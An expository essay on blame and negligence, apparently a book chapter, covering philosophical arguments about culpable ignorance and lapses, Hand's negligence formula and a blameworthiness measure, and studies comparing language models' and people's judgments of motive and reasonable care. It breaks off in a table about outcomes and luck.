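*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) uses a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. In four versions of the story, the doctor either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, broadly matched people's ranking of the doctor's character. But they rated the doctor's wish to harm or embarrass the colleague an average of 1.07 points lower than people did on a six-point scale. People rated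 this motive 0.66 points higher when the doctor reported the colleague than when the doctor kept quiet, while the change in the models' ratings ranged from −0.38 to +0.49. The models' answers also clustered near the top of the scale, and Gemini's ratings of the doctor's sense of duty did not vary at all in two of the four versions.

A model might detect malice but not report it, because fine-tuning discourages unkind remarks about someone who exposes fraud. Wu and Shi (2026) tested this on Gemma 4 12B in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*. They trained a probe for each motive on texts that state the motive outright, then applied it at the point where the model was about to give its rating. They put the probe's reading and the rating on a common scale, where 0 is the level for texts that state the opposite motive and 1 is the level for texts that state the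 motive itself.

When the doctor reported the fraud to the hospital, the probe for the wish to harm read 0.10 and the model's rating was −0.02. When the doctor reported it to the authorities, the probe read 0.16 and the rating was 0.01. Neither difference between probe and rating was statistically significant, so the model did not seem to be understating the wish to harm by much. The probe could detect malice, since it read between 0.90 and 1.01 when the story stated that the doctor wanted to harm the colleague. For duty, the probe read 0.69 and the rating was 1.18, so the model reported a stronger sense of duty than the probe detected.

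The researchers also asked Gemma to explain a similar whistleblower's conduct in its own words. It mentioned a wish to hurt or embarrass the colleagues in at most 1% of its answers, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers. When the prompt included a sentence giving the whistleblower a grudge, Gemma mentioned such a wish in 55% to 93% of its answers. Four recent Claude models also rated the doctor who reported the fraud as less hostile than people did. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same probes on those models.

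The original story doesn't establish whether the doctor was malicious, so people's suspicions can't serve as a standard of accuracy. The difference still matters for blame. If someone asks a model why a colleague reported them, the model will probably cite the colleague's sense of duty unless the person also mentions that the colleague had a grudge.

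## What negligence is and whether it deserves blame

The forgetful cook did not want the guest to fall ill and did not foresee it, so any blame must be for a lack of care.

Greenberg, in *But What Does that Say About Me?*, defines negligence in the legal sense as a breach of a duty of care that harms the person to whom the duty is owed. One example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without finding out that her patient is allergic to it. Another is a teacher on a beach trip who doesn't count the pupils properly and leaves one stranded as the tide comes in.

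For the forgetful cook to be negligent, four things must be true. The cook must owe the guest a duty of care. The duty must set a standard, which is what a reasonable cook would do, such as reading the label. The cook must breach the duty by falling below that standard, and the breach must cause the illness.

The misled cook read the label, so there was no breach and the illness was a blameless accident. If the forgetful cook's sauce contains no peanuts, there is a breach but no harm. The case is harder if the cook forgets to read a label that was wrong anyway, and the guest falls ill. This cook breached the duty, but the but-for test applies to the failure to read the label, not to serving the dish. Reading the label would not have prevented the illness, so under that test the breach did not cause it.

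### Careless conduct and a careless mind

The legal definition of negligence does not include what the cook was thinking. The gambling cook also owed a duty, breached it and made the guest ill, so the conduct was negligent in this sense even though the state of mind was reckless.

Philosophers usually mean something narrower by "negligence". Clarke's *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission* starts from H. L. A. Hart's example of a workman mending a roof who throws slates into a busy street without looking to see whether anyone is passing. Clarke supposes that the danger never occurred to him. Many writers define negligence by this failure to think of a risk, which separates the workman from someone who thinks of the passers-by and throws the slates anyway. Michael Moore and Heidi Hurd disagree, because they hold that a person can notice a risk and still be merely negligent if the risk is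 small enough.

A person can act carefully without paying attention. For example, a cook who is daydreaming about a holiday may still read every label out of habit. Another cook may worry about a diner's allergy all evening and still pick up the wrong spoon, and a court might find that this cook breached the duty of care.

Studies that ask about "negligence" may therefore measure different things. In *Age-Related Differences in Moral Judgment*, Margoni, Geipel and colleagues (2023) asked how much an agent *should have believed* that an accident was very likely. The anxious cook should score low on that question, because nothing was wrong with the cook's beliefs.

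Forgetting is hard to classify because a person who forgets something usually still knows it. Douglas Husak compares such a person to a baseball batter who knows he has two strikes but shouldn't be concentrating on it. Husak uses the term "true negligence" only for people who were never aware of the risk in time to avert it. The forgetful cook was aware of the allergy, because the guest mentioned it. But Clarke points out that people who forget often have all the relevant information and fail to draw the obvious conclusion. The cook may know that the guest can't eat peanuts and that some sauces contain them, but never connect the two facts.

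### The argument from ignorance

The gambling cook decided to risk the guest's health, but the forgetful cook made no such decision. The philosophers Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen used this difference to argue that many negligent people do not deserve blame, though both can still accept that these people act wrongly. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, calls the distinction between a wrong act and a blameworthy agent the crucial one in this area.

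The argument runs as follows:

1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for the act only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
2. They are to blame for the ignorance only if it goes back to something they did, or failed to do, while knowing that this was wrong.
3. Many negligent people have no such knowing wrong in their past.
4. So many negligent people are not to blame for what they do.

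Rosen's *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) defends the opening premise, which makes good intuitive sense. The misled cook's ignorance is an excuse, but it would not be if the cook had deliberately avoided reading the label in order to plead ignorance later. The natural explanation is that ignorance excuses people only when it is not their own fault.

The next premise depends on the idea that people cannot choose what to believe. A cook can't choose to know what is in the sauce, but can choose to read the label or take a course on allergies. Holly Smith calls an act or omission that leaves someone ignorant a *benighting act*. The forgetful cook's benighting act was not reading the label. But it never occurred to the cook to read it, so the cook did not know that this omission was wrong either. By the opening premise, the cook is to blame for the omission only if also to blame for not knowing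 it was wrong, and that depends on an earlier benighting act. Perhaps the cook skipped an allergy course last spring to go to the beach, knowing this was wrong. In that case the blame traces back to that choice. If there is no knowing wrong anywhere in the chain, the cook is not to blame for any of it.

For Zimmerman and Rosen, a person knowingly does wrong only if they are thinking at the time that the act is wrong, all things considered, and do it anyway (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, 2018). Philosophers call this *akrasia*, or weakness of will.

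Clarke notes that the sceptics draw different conclusions. Zimmerman argues that people are rarely to blame for what they do in ignorance. Rosen makes the weaker claim that we are rarely *justified* in thinking they are to blame. This is harder to reject, because outsiders can seldom tell whether a person knowingly did wrong at some point in the past.

Rosen also applies the argument to people who know all the facts but do not know that their conduct is wrong, such as a Hittite lord in the ancient Near East who buys and sells slaves in a society where nobody objects to slavery. Rosen concludes that if the lord is not to blame for his moral ignorance, he is not to blame for trading in slaves. The argument implies that very few wrongdoers are to blame, and most philosophers think it must therefore contain a mistake.

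### The dog in the hot car

In his book *Who Knew?* (2009), George Sher designed a case to test arguments of this kind. Alessandra drives to her children's school on a hot day with the family's border collie, Sheba, in the back of the van. Collecting the children has never taken long, so she leaves the dog inside. At the school she spends several hours sorting out misbehaviour, unwise punishment and administrative mistakes, and she forgets about Sheba. When she and the children return, the dog is unconscious from the heat.

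Most readers think Alessandra is to blame, yet it is hard to find anything she did while knowing it was wrong. She meant to leave the dog for a few minutes, which had always been safe. She could have set an alarm on her phone, but she had no reason to expect a delay. She also loves the dog. The case therefore supports the premise that some negligent people did nothing earlier that they knew was wrong. One case can't show that such people are common, although Clarke, in *Ignorance, Revision, and Commonsense*, agrees that clear-eyed wrongdoing is relatively rare.

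Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless think that cases like this usually include an earlier failure to guard against forgetting. In their view, someone who is aware that they risk forgetting can be to blame for what follows, even if they never judged that taking the risk was wrong. Alessandra knew it was very hot, and may have had some inkling that it would be bad to forget a dog in a van. On this view, a knowing wrong requires less awareness than the sceptics think, but the view doesn't explain how Alessandra could be to blame if she had no inkling at all.

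Even when someone has done an earlier wrong, it is unclear how much blame they deserve for the later act. Goodrich defends the moderate view that people are culpable to some degree, but not necessarily fully, for what they do in ignorance because of the earlier benighting acts that left them ignorant. On this view, the cook who went to the beach instead of the allergy course would deserve some blame for the illness, but perhaps less than the gambling cook.

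Another way out is to deny that Alessandra was ignorant. She would have said "in the van" if the head teacher had asked where the dog was, so in one sense she knew all along. Several philosophers hold that such a stored belief is enough for blame. Zimmerman replies that people cannot act on a belief, or in defiance of it, while it is out of mind, so it plays no part in their reasons. This reply seems wrong about a man who is planning an assault and thinking only about how to avoid being caught, since he may well go ahead *despite* his stored belief that assault is wrong. But Alessandra's belief about the dog had no effect on what she did that afternoon, so the reply seems right about her.

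William FitzPatrick accepts that a person is to blame for an act done in ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance, but he thinks they can be to blame for ignorance that comes from a vice such as laziness, arrogance or lack of curiosity. His example is Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who believes his aggressive methods are permissible. FitzPatrick thinks Potter is to blame for this belief if arrogance stopped him from questioning it, even though he never knew he was doing wrong. Neil Levy, another sceptic, objects that Potter does not regard his arrogance as a vice and so has no reason, from his own point of view, to correct it. Even if FitzPatrick is right about Potter, his proposal does not show that Alessandra is to blame, because she was neither arrogant nor lazy.

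Clarke instead rejects the opening premise. In his variation on Sher's story, nothing looks wrong until the lapse. Bob parks at his daughter's school at 2:45, in a space he must leave by 3:00 to make room for the buses. He is normally gone in two minutes. This time an administrator wrongly insists that his daughter has misbehaved, the conversation takes half an hour, and Bob forgets the car and holds up the buses. Clarke thinks Bob may not be to blame for forgetting, because remembering is not an action and Bob had no obligation to set himself reminders. But he thinks Bob is to blame for failing to move the car, because his forgetting fell below a standard suited to his abilities and situation. If a bomb had gone off outside the school, the same lapse would have met that standard, and Bob would have had an excuse.

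Zimmerman has a counterexample to this kind of view. Sam walks past a department store without knowing that its next customer will win a prize. He could have gone in, but his wife can't reasonably blame him for not winning, and Zimmerman says this is because he was unaware of the chance. Clarke responds by changing the story. Suppose Sam had read in that morning's paper that a mannequin in the window would raise its hand when the prize was about to be won, and he walked past the raised hand without making the connection. Then his wife could reasonably blame him. Sam is equally unaware in both versions, so his unawareness can't be what excuses him in the original. The better explanation is that his unawareness in the original wasn't substandard.

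### Why a lapse might deserve blame

Why should falling below a standard make someone blameworthy if they did not choose to fall below it? Hart's answer to the legal version of this question was that it is enough if people had the normal physical and mental capacities to do what the law requires, and a fair opportunity to use them. Those capacities include being able to think before acting and to tell a dangerous situation from a harmless one. He was responding to lawyers who thought that punishing negligence amounted to strict liability, because the offender had no guilty state of mind. Alessandra meets both of Hart's conditions because she has a good memory and had several hours to use it, whereas someone with a defective memory could not have helped forgetting.

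The sceptics reply that having a capacity is different from controlling when it works. Alessandra could not decide to remember the dog, because she would already have had to be thinking of it to make that decision. Levy adds that it is unclear what "she could have remembered" means. If it means that she would usually remember the dog during a long row at the school, it may be false. If it means only that she would remember in some possible situation, it is true of almost everyone who forgets anything, so people with a perfectly good excuse would no longer be excused.

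Greenberg, who is not a sceptic about negligence, takes a further objection from the legal philosopher Andrew Simester, which is that Hart does not explain why failing to use a capacity reflects *badly* on a person. Greenberg thinks this also counts against Joseph Raz's theory, in which people are responsible when their rational powers malfunction in matters they can normally handle with ease. An example is a driver who forgets to check his brakes and runs into the car in front. Greenberg's objection is that some malfunctions of this kind reveal nothing bad about the person. Greenberg's solution is to require both the capacity to do better and some ill will or lack of good will.

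Sher looks for the missing connection in the causes of the lapse. According to a review of his book *Who Knew?* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds people responsible for wrongs they are unaware of on two conditions. They must have had evidence that the act was wrong and failed to recognise that it was when an applicable standard required them to, and the failure must come from the attitudes, dispositions and traits that make them who they are. Alessandra forgot the dog because she is devoted to her children and anxious about conflict. Neither trait is a fault, and the first is a virtue, but Sher thinks blame for the lapse is a response to the whole person who produced it.

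Levy accepts that a person is responsible for an act only if it originates in them, but denies that this is enough. Alessandra's devotion to her children caused her to forget, but it shows nothing bad about her attitude to the dog. Moore and Hurd object that it is easy to see why a conscious choice matters to blame, but much harder to see why it matters that a lapse came from the same brain that produces a person's choices. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, asks whether Sher blames Alessandra's character, her action or her psychological make-up. The most serious difficulty for Sher seems to be that he shows the lapse was hers but not that she deserves to suffer for it.

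Angela Smith connects lapses to what people care about. Someone who forgets a close friend's birthday may reveal that the friend does not matter much to them, and the friend can reasonably resent this. The account works well for a cook who never remembers allergies because he thinks guests who have them are a nuisance. But parents forget things that matter enormously to them, and Sher wrote his story so that Alessandra's lapse does not come from indifference. Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that people read a lack of concern into such cases merely because the result was bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some evidence against them from Samuel Murray and colleagues (2019), who found that people's judgements about forgetting depended mainly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember, and less on how much the person seemed to care.

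Murray proposes that people have a capacity for *vigilance*, which brings relevant matters to mind at the right time and gives them direct control over how aware they are. On this view, Alessandra's fault was poor vigilance, and she could have done better without first thinking of the dog. Sceptics can answer that vigilance makes remembering more likely without putting it under her control. If she must decide to be vigilant, they can also ask whether she knew she ought to be, and the argument from ignorance applies again.

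The debate has largely stalled because Sher and Clarke rely on the judgement that people like Alessandra are to blame, while the sceptics think a sound theory should overrule it. Clarke rightly notes that the judgement does not seem to come from bias or factual error, but it may be less clear than it looks. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses another of Sher's cases, a ferry pilot who daydreams about his girlfriend and hits rocks marked on the chart. Readers will agree that he is "responsible", but some may mean that he should lose his licence and others that they think less of him as a friend. Taking away his licence could be sensible even if he deserves no blame.

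If a vignette states only that a cook "forgot", readers have to guess whether the cook could easily have remembered, cared about the guest or had skipped the allergy course. Two raters may disagree about the blame because they assumed different facts about the cook.

### Putting numbers on care

The reasonable person standard also has to specify how much care is enough. A cook can always take one more precaution, and at some point it becomes unreasonable to expect another. Learned Hand proposed a rule for finding that point in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that sank in New York harbour.

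In January 1944, a tug's crew adjusted the lines that tied the barge *Anna C* and several others to a Manhattan pier. The barges broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Her attendant, the bargee, had left 21 hours earlier and later invented a story to explain his absence. Judge Learned Hand found that the tug's crew would have ignored any protest from the bargee about the lines, so his absence did not cause the barges to break loose. But a bargee on board would have noticed the damage and called for help, and tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat. His absence was therefore a cause of the sinking, and Hand had to decide whether the owner should have had someone on board.

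Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on three things: the probability P that the barge will break away, the loss L if it does, and the burden B of taking adequate precautions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

He put no figures into the formula. The probability was high because it was wartime and crews were constantly moving barges in a crowded harbour. Against that, he wrote that a barge must not become the bargee's prison. He concluded that the owner should have had a bargee on board during daylight working hours, unless there was an excuse, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

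To apply the rule to the cook, suppose that serving the sauce unchecked has a 1 in 200 chance of making the guest seriously ill, and that the illness would cost £20,000 in treatment, lost earnings and suffering. P × L is then £100. Reading the label takes a minute of the cook's time, worth, say, £1, so the cook should read it.

Precautions seldom remove the whole risk, so it is more accurate to count only the part they remove. If labels are right nine times in ten, reading this one lowers the chance of illness from 0.005 to 0.0005, which reduces the expected harm by 0.0045 × £20,000 = £90 and leaves £10. A £15 test kit would then not be worth buying, even if it never failed, although it would have been if the sauce had no label.

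Hand's rule applies to the cook's conduct, whether or not the cook thought of the danger. Using it also means putting a price on an illness. The burden and the loss usually fall on different people, and a guest might object to having their health weighed against a cook's spare minute as if both belonged to the same person.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness uses similar ingredients. It compares what the agent did with an alternative:

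degree of blameworthiness = fall in the chance of harm × (N − extra cost) / N

The fall is how much less likely the harm would have been under the alternative, or 0 if the alternative was no safer. The extra cost is 0 if the alternative was no more costly. If there are several alternatives, the agent's degree is the highest that any of them gives. N is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and the larger it is, the less the extra cost excuses the agent.

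Suppose Bob could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own. His sacrifice would have cut the chance of Tom's death from 1 to 0, the largest possible drop, but people don't usually blame someone for refusing to die. If Bob's death has a cost of 99 and N is 100, his degree of blameworthiness is 0.01. If N is 10,000, it is 0.99. Whoever uses the formula chooses N, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that this choice is partly subjective.

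The measure applies to one outcome at a time. In another of their examples, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it would cut one person's chance of dying to 0.2 but would not save the other five. Someone who doesn't pull it has a degree of 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling it has no downside, 0.8 for the sixth.

The next table applies both formulas to the cook, with N set at 500 and costs in pounds. The loss from the mild rash is only £100. In the last row, the sauce almost always gives the guest this rash, and the cook could prevent it by making a different dish for £90.

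| Precaution not taken | Fall in chance of harm | Expected saving | Cost | Negligent under Hand's rule? | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the label, serious illness | 0.0045 | £90 | £1 | Yes | 0.0045 |
| Reading the label, mild rash | 0.0045 | £0.45 | £1 | No | 0.0045 |
| Making another dish, mild rash | 0.8 | £80 | £90 | No | 0.66 |

Hand's rule depends on how bad the harm is, so it requires the cook to read the label to prevent a serious illness but not to prevent a rash. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives the same number for both, because it measures how much the cook's choice raised the chance of the outcome, not how bad the outcome is. Someone deciding how much to blame the cook would have to consider the severity separately.

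The formulas also treat cost differently. Making another dish costs £10 more than it saves, so under Hand's rule a cook who doesn't make one is not negligent. In the other formula, cost reduces blameworthiness gradually, and the cook's blameworthiness is still 0.66. It would be 0.08 if N were 100 and 0.79 if N were 5,000.

A degree of 0.0045 seems far too low for a cook who could have prevented a serious illness by glancing at a jar. It is low because the formula uses only the probabilities before the act, so the cook gets the same number whether or not the guest falls ill. People usually judge conduct more harshly once they know it ended badly.

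Like Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, the degree of blameworthiness depends on whose estimate of the chances is used. The forgetful cook thought there was no danger, so on the cook's own estimate reading the label would have made no difference, and the degree is 0. That matches the sceptics' verdict on a cook who hadn't knowingly done wrong earlier. A reasonable cook's estimate gives a degree above 0, which is closer to Hart's view, provided that the forgetful cook could have thought of the label.

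## How people and models decide what care was reasonable

Whether the forgetful cook was negligent depends on what a reasonable cook would have done, and "reasonable" can mean either what people usually do or what they ought to do. Suppose that only one cook in ten in this city reads the label before serving a guest with an allergy. The forgetful cook then met the first standard but fell short of the second, as nine cooks in ten do.

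The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that life in society requires "a certain average of conduct", and many scholars have taken him to mean that reasonable care is average care. Critics such as Peter Westen reply that average people sometimes behave badly, and that bad behaviour isn't right just because it is common. Learned Hand took a similar view in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where he accepted that common prudence is usually reasonable but thought some precautions so important that leaving them out is inexcusable even if everyone does it. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court went further and called evidence of how other people would have acted "beside the point". The standard could also lie between average and ideal care, since negligence law doesn't demand every possible precaution.

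### Between the average and the ideal

Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, tested whether ordinary people put the reasonable amount of something between the average and the ideal. In the main experiment, 217 people answered questions online about 13 quantities that can matter in court. One group estimated the average amount of each, another the ideal amount, and another the reasonable amount. A fourth group estimated the legally reasonable amount after reading how juries use the idea. These are some of the mean answers:

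| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Legally reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Interest rate on a loan (%) | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Lawyer's hourly fee to a charity ($) | 134 | 51 | 76 |
| Hours' notice before a landlord enters | 28.1 | 35.5 | 30.9 |
| Hours spent considering a risky business offer | 17.8 | 32.3 | 33.3 |
| Chance that a polluting company pollutes again (%) | 54.4 | 32.4 | 58.5 |

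The legally reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for 11 of the 13 quantities, and for nine of those 11 it was closer to the ideal. The last two rows of the table are the exceptions. Two smaller experiments with everyday quantities, such as hours of television watched in a day, showed the same pattern for 17 of 20 items in one and 18 of 20 in the other.

One weakness is that Tobia asked different people for each estimate and compared the groups' means. If half of the people asked for the reasonable amount gave the average amount and the other half gave the ideal, their mean would fall in between even though nobody had blended the two. Tobia does consider another explanation, that people disagree about the ideal and settle on the middle of the various ideals. The reasonable amount should then fall on either side of the mean ideal about equally often, but it nearly always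 fell on the side nearer the average.

### Custom and cost in four accident stories

Hand's rule is one way to decide what people ought to do. It weighs a precaution's cost against the expected harm. *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) tested whether jurors think this way or go by what others do. Ninety-nine people in the United States judged four cases in which a company had decided against a precaution that would have prevented an injury. In one, a transport company bought ordinary trucks to haul chemicals instead of trucks with reinforced sides, and a man was burned in a crash.

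Participants read that either 10% or 90% of those in the company's position would have bought the reinforced trucks. They also read that these trucks would have saved society an expected $50,000 and cost the company either $25,000 or $75,000 extra. Under Hand's rule, the company was negligent only at the lower price. Each participant saw all four combinations of custom and cost, each in a different story, with a standard jury instruction on negligence.

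Participants gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. Jaeger turned the two answers into one score, on what the article calls a 21-point scale:

score = 11 + confidence, if the verdict is "negligent"

score = 10 − confidence, if the verdict is "not negligent"

A juror with a confidence of 7 scored 18 if they found the company negligent and 3 if they cleared it.

The average score rose from 10.27 when 10% would have taken the precaution to 15.25 when 90% would have, a difference of 4.98 points, and the share of negligence verdicts rose from 49% to 77%. Cost made a difference of only 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.134). Custom had just as clear an effect on the first case each person read, before they could compare it with others, which suggests the effect did not depend on people guessing the study's purpose from the changing percentages.

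The two prices differed less than the two percentages did, so Jaeger repeated the experiment with 111 people and a much wider gap between the prices. The precaution now cost either a ninth of what it would save or nine times as much. Custom moved the score by 3.0 points, while cost moved it by 0.2 in the wrong direction.

When Jaeger tried the stories on a small law-and-economics class, nearly all the students judged the cases by cost, so the stories did contain enough information to apply Hand's rule. Other jurors may dislike judging care this way. In earlier experiments by Kip Viscusi, people often wanted to punish companies that had explicitly weighed safety against money. A company that skips an expensive precaution can look as if it has put a price on someone's injury.

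Custom did not fully determine participants' verdicts either. In the first experiment, 42% found the company negligent even when few others would have taken the precaution and it cost more than it would save. Jaeger suspects some of them were applying something close to strict liability.

Two further experiments left out cost and varied custom in five steps from 0% to 90%. Average negligence scores rose fairly steadily as custom increased. If people equated reasonable care with average care, the scores should have jumped at around 50%, and if they expected everyone to match the most careful people, the jump should have come much earlier. In the last experiment, the defendants were individuals, and one of the five stories involved a failure of memory, like the forgetful cook's. The average score across the stories rose from 6.6 when nobody else would have avoided the accident to 13.7 when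 90% would have. A jury would probably be much harder on the forgetful cook in a city where nearly every cook reads the label.

These results support Tobia's account of the average and make it unlikely that people arrive at the ideal by weighing costs. Tobia (2026) reaches a similar view in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* after reviewing later studies, which count against the idea that people judge reasonableness by an intuitive cost-benefit analysis or a demanding moral test.

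### The experiment with models as jurors

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated Jaeger's experiment on language models. Arbel presented every story in a new session with no record of the others, and treated the sessions as separate participants.

In half of the sessions the model also had to play one of 99 invented people, and in the other half it answered as itself. One of the invented people was Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic woman who finished high school, owns her home, leans Democrat and has an IQ of 102.

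Arbel used eight models across the whole project, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. All eight took part in a separate experiment on consent, but only seven were used in the negligence experiment. Seven models, 99 personas, four stories and two conditions (with and without a persona) make 5,544 answers, of which 5,529 were usable.

The table shows how much each fact raised the negligence score. A positive number means the judgement was harsher when the precaution was common or worth its cost.

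| | Effect of custom | Effect of cost |
|---|---|---|
| People, Jaeger's first experiment | 4.98 | 1.11 |
| People, wider cost gap | 3.02 | −0.18 |
| Seven models with personas | 9.71 | 4.41 |
| Seven models without personas | 8.50 | 6.75 |

With personas, custom mattered more than cost, as it did for people, but its effect was nearly twice as large as in people. A lawyer could learn from a model that jurors will probably care that most companies fit a certain safety guard. But deciding whether to settle the case depends on how much that evidence would change the verdict, and the model would exaggerate that change.

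Part of the exaggeration may come from the way the score combines verdicts with confidence. If a juror with a confidence of 5 changes from "not negligent" to "negligent", the score rises from 5 to 16. With a confidence of 9, it rises from 1 to 20. A model that is more confident in its verdicts than people are would therefore show a larger effect of custom, even if custom changed no more of its verdicts than of theirs.

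The models also differed from one another. Mistral Medium came closest to people overall, with effects of 7.42 for custom and 1.69 for cost. Custom affected the judgements of GPT-5 Chat and DeepSeek R1 far more than it affected people's. Gemini 2.5 Pro's custom effect of 6.23 was closer to the human figure than Mistral Medium's. But unlike people, Gemini gave cost more weight than custom, even when it had a persona.

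Personas brought the effect of cost closer to the human figure and pushed the effect of custom slightly further away, reducing the average error by about 0.8 points. They also changed how the models handled conflicts between custom and cost, as when one company skips a common precaution that costs more than it saves and another skips a rare precaution that is worth its cost. The gap between the two companies' average scores is the effect of custom minus the effect of cost. People were harsher on the first company by about 3.9 points. The models were harsher on it by about 5 points with personas, but by less than 2 without them.

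Arbel suggests that personas may bring out lay ways of thinking that the models have learned, but cannot rule out that the personas only add random noise. People who ask a chatbot about an accident don't normally give it a persona, so the results without personas are probably a better guide to what users see.

### Lay reasoning or legal doctrine

Arbel infers that the models have learned how ordinary people think about care and are not just repeating the law. According to legal and economic texts, custom is only evidence of what is reasonable, and cost should decide. A model that repeated these texts should give more weight to cost, but most of the models gave more weight to custom.

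But this argument requires the law to give custom less weight than it does. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats following custom as evidence of reasonable care and departing from it as evidence of negligence. Jaeger also notes that no US state tells juries to apply Hand's formula. A model that had learned only legal doctrine could easily respond to both custom and cost, as these models did.

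The models' reaction to cost is the larger problem for the inference. Arbel suggests that the models may have learned from legal texts that cost matters, or that people may care about cost a little and Jaeger's experiment may have been too small to detect it. Jaeger's repeat of the experiment used a far greater difference between cheap and expensive precautions, and its results still make a human effect of more than about one point unlikely. The models' 4.41 points, and especially the 6.75 without personas, therefore seem not to come from the judgments of ordinary jurors.

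Because people ignored cost, Jaeger could also rule out the possibility that they were reacting to every piece of information in the story. That possibility remains for the models, which reacted to both pieces and may simply have treated any number near the end of a story as important.

Another possibility is that the models recalled Jaeger's article, which came out with the text of the stories in 2021, well before the models did. Separate sessions keep a model from adjusting one answer to fit another, but the model could still have been trained on the study. Recall can't be the whole explanation, though, since a model copying Jaeger's results would have ignored cost.

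Arbel's experiment on consent gives the inference better support. It repeated a study by Roseanna Sommers, in which a customer buys something mainly to earn reward points and plans to give the item to charity. In one version the shop assistant lies about what the item is, and in the other about whether it earns points. People said that the lie about points mattered more to the customer, but also that the customer had consented more in that version. Under standard legal doctrine, the customer would have consented less, because the lie concerned what the customer cared about. Seven of the eight models also rated consent higher when the lie was about points.

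In this case the models' effect was too small, with a difference in consent of 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.04 for people. Halving every effect therefore would not correct a model's answers. Together, the two experiments suggest that models have learned both lay and legal ways of judging, and that the prompt influences which one affects the answer more.

### Twenty-five reasonable amounts

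*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, September 2026) applied Tobia's method to many more models. It used Tobia's 13 legal quantities and added 12, such as how long a police traffic stop should take and how many hours a 12-year-old can stay home alone. About half of the 500 human participants estimated the reasonable amount of each, and the rest estimated the ideal amount. The researchers then asked 26 models, all released in 2024 or 2025, for the reasonable amount of each quantity 20 times.

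Most of these questions are about amounts rather than blame. Someone who thinks 15 minutes is reasonable for a traffic stop hasn't said how much blame an officer deserves for making one last an hour. The researchers also told the models to give a number without any reasoning, which may have affected the answers.

The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's, but the two distributions differed significantly for 23 of the 25 quantities. With about 500 model answers and 230 human answers per quantity, even a modest difference can be significant. A more useful measure is the chance that a randomly chosen model answer is higher than a randomly chosen human one, counting a tie as half. This would be 50% if neither group tended to give higher numbers. It differed significantly from 50% for 19 quantities, but was above 80% or below 20% for only four. The researchers found no difference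 on any of their three tests for building delays or for the number of inappropriate comments a colleague can make before someone should report them.

The median answer for the number of days the government can detain an immigrant before removal was 10 for people and 90 for models. That gap makes it hard to accept Patel and colleagues' claim that the typical model answer was never wildly different from the typical human one. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, so the models may have been repeating a legal figure that most people don't know.

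Models also agreed with one another more than people did. Nearly all of them said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice. For the price of a permit to demonstrate in a public park, at least half of the models' answers were exactly $50, while half of people's answers were $75 or more away from the human median. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The agreement resembles the uniform answers that earlier models gave about the chairman, although here it extends across models from six companies. There were exceptions, such as immigration detention, where the models' answers were much more spread out than people's.

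Some of the differences favoured the government or companies:

| Median answer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a polluting company pollutes again | 50% | 30% |
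| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

The evidence for a general lean is suggestive at best. The researchers acknowledge that they did not design the questions to detect one, and some other answers point the opposite way. The models tended to set a lower price than people did for the demonstration permit, and to accept fewer data breaches at a technology company. The pollution question is also ambiguous. In Tobia's study, people put the *ideal* chance of a repeat offence at 32%, so a model's answer of 30% may reflect what ought to happen rather than trust in the company. The answer on car safety is harder to explain away, because 5% is well below even the 12.8% that Tobia's participants gave as the average.

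The researchers also compared the models with different groups of people. They put the answers to all 25 questions on a common scale and measured how closely each group's overall pattern matched the models'. The models were closer to men than to women, to white people than to others, to people aged 45 and over than to younger people, and to people with a bachelor's degree than to those without one.

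These differences were small. The similarity was 0.702 for white respondents and 0.686 for all others, and the largest gap, for education, had a Cohen's d of only 0.25. All four gaps were highly significant, but the researchers calculated this from thousands of simulated comparisons. The human groups themselves differed significantly on only three of the 25 questions. The clearest case was the hourly fee a charity should pay a lawyer. People with a degree gave higher figures than people without one, and the answers from every family of models were significantly closer to the graduates' answers.

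## How outcomes and luck change blame

A cook who forgets to check a label is equally careless whether or not the guest falls ill, but people usually judge carelessness after they know how things turned out. To measure what the result adds, psychologists cross two facts in a vignette: what the agent believed and what then happened. This gives four versions of the story:

| | The guest falls ill | The guest stays well |
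|---|---|---|
| The cook wants the guest ill and believes the dish contains peanuts | Harm meant and done: the spiteful cook | Failed attempt: the jar says "peanut paste" but holds sunflower paste |
| The cook means no harm and believes the dish is safe | Accident: the misled cook | Neither: an ordinary dinner |

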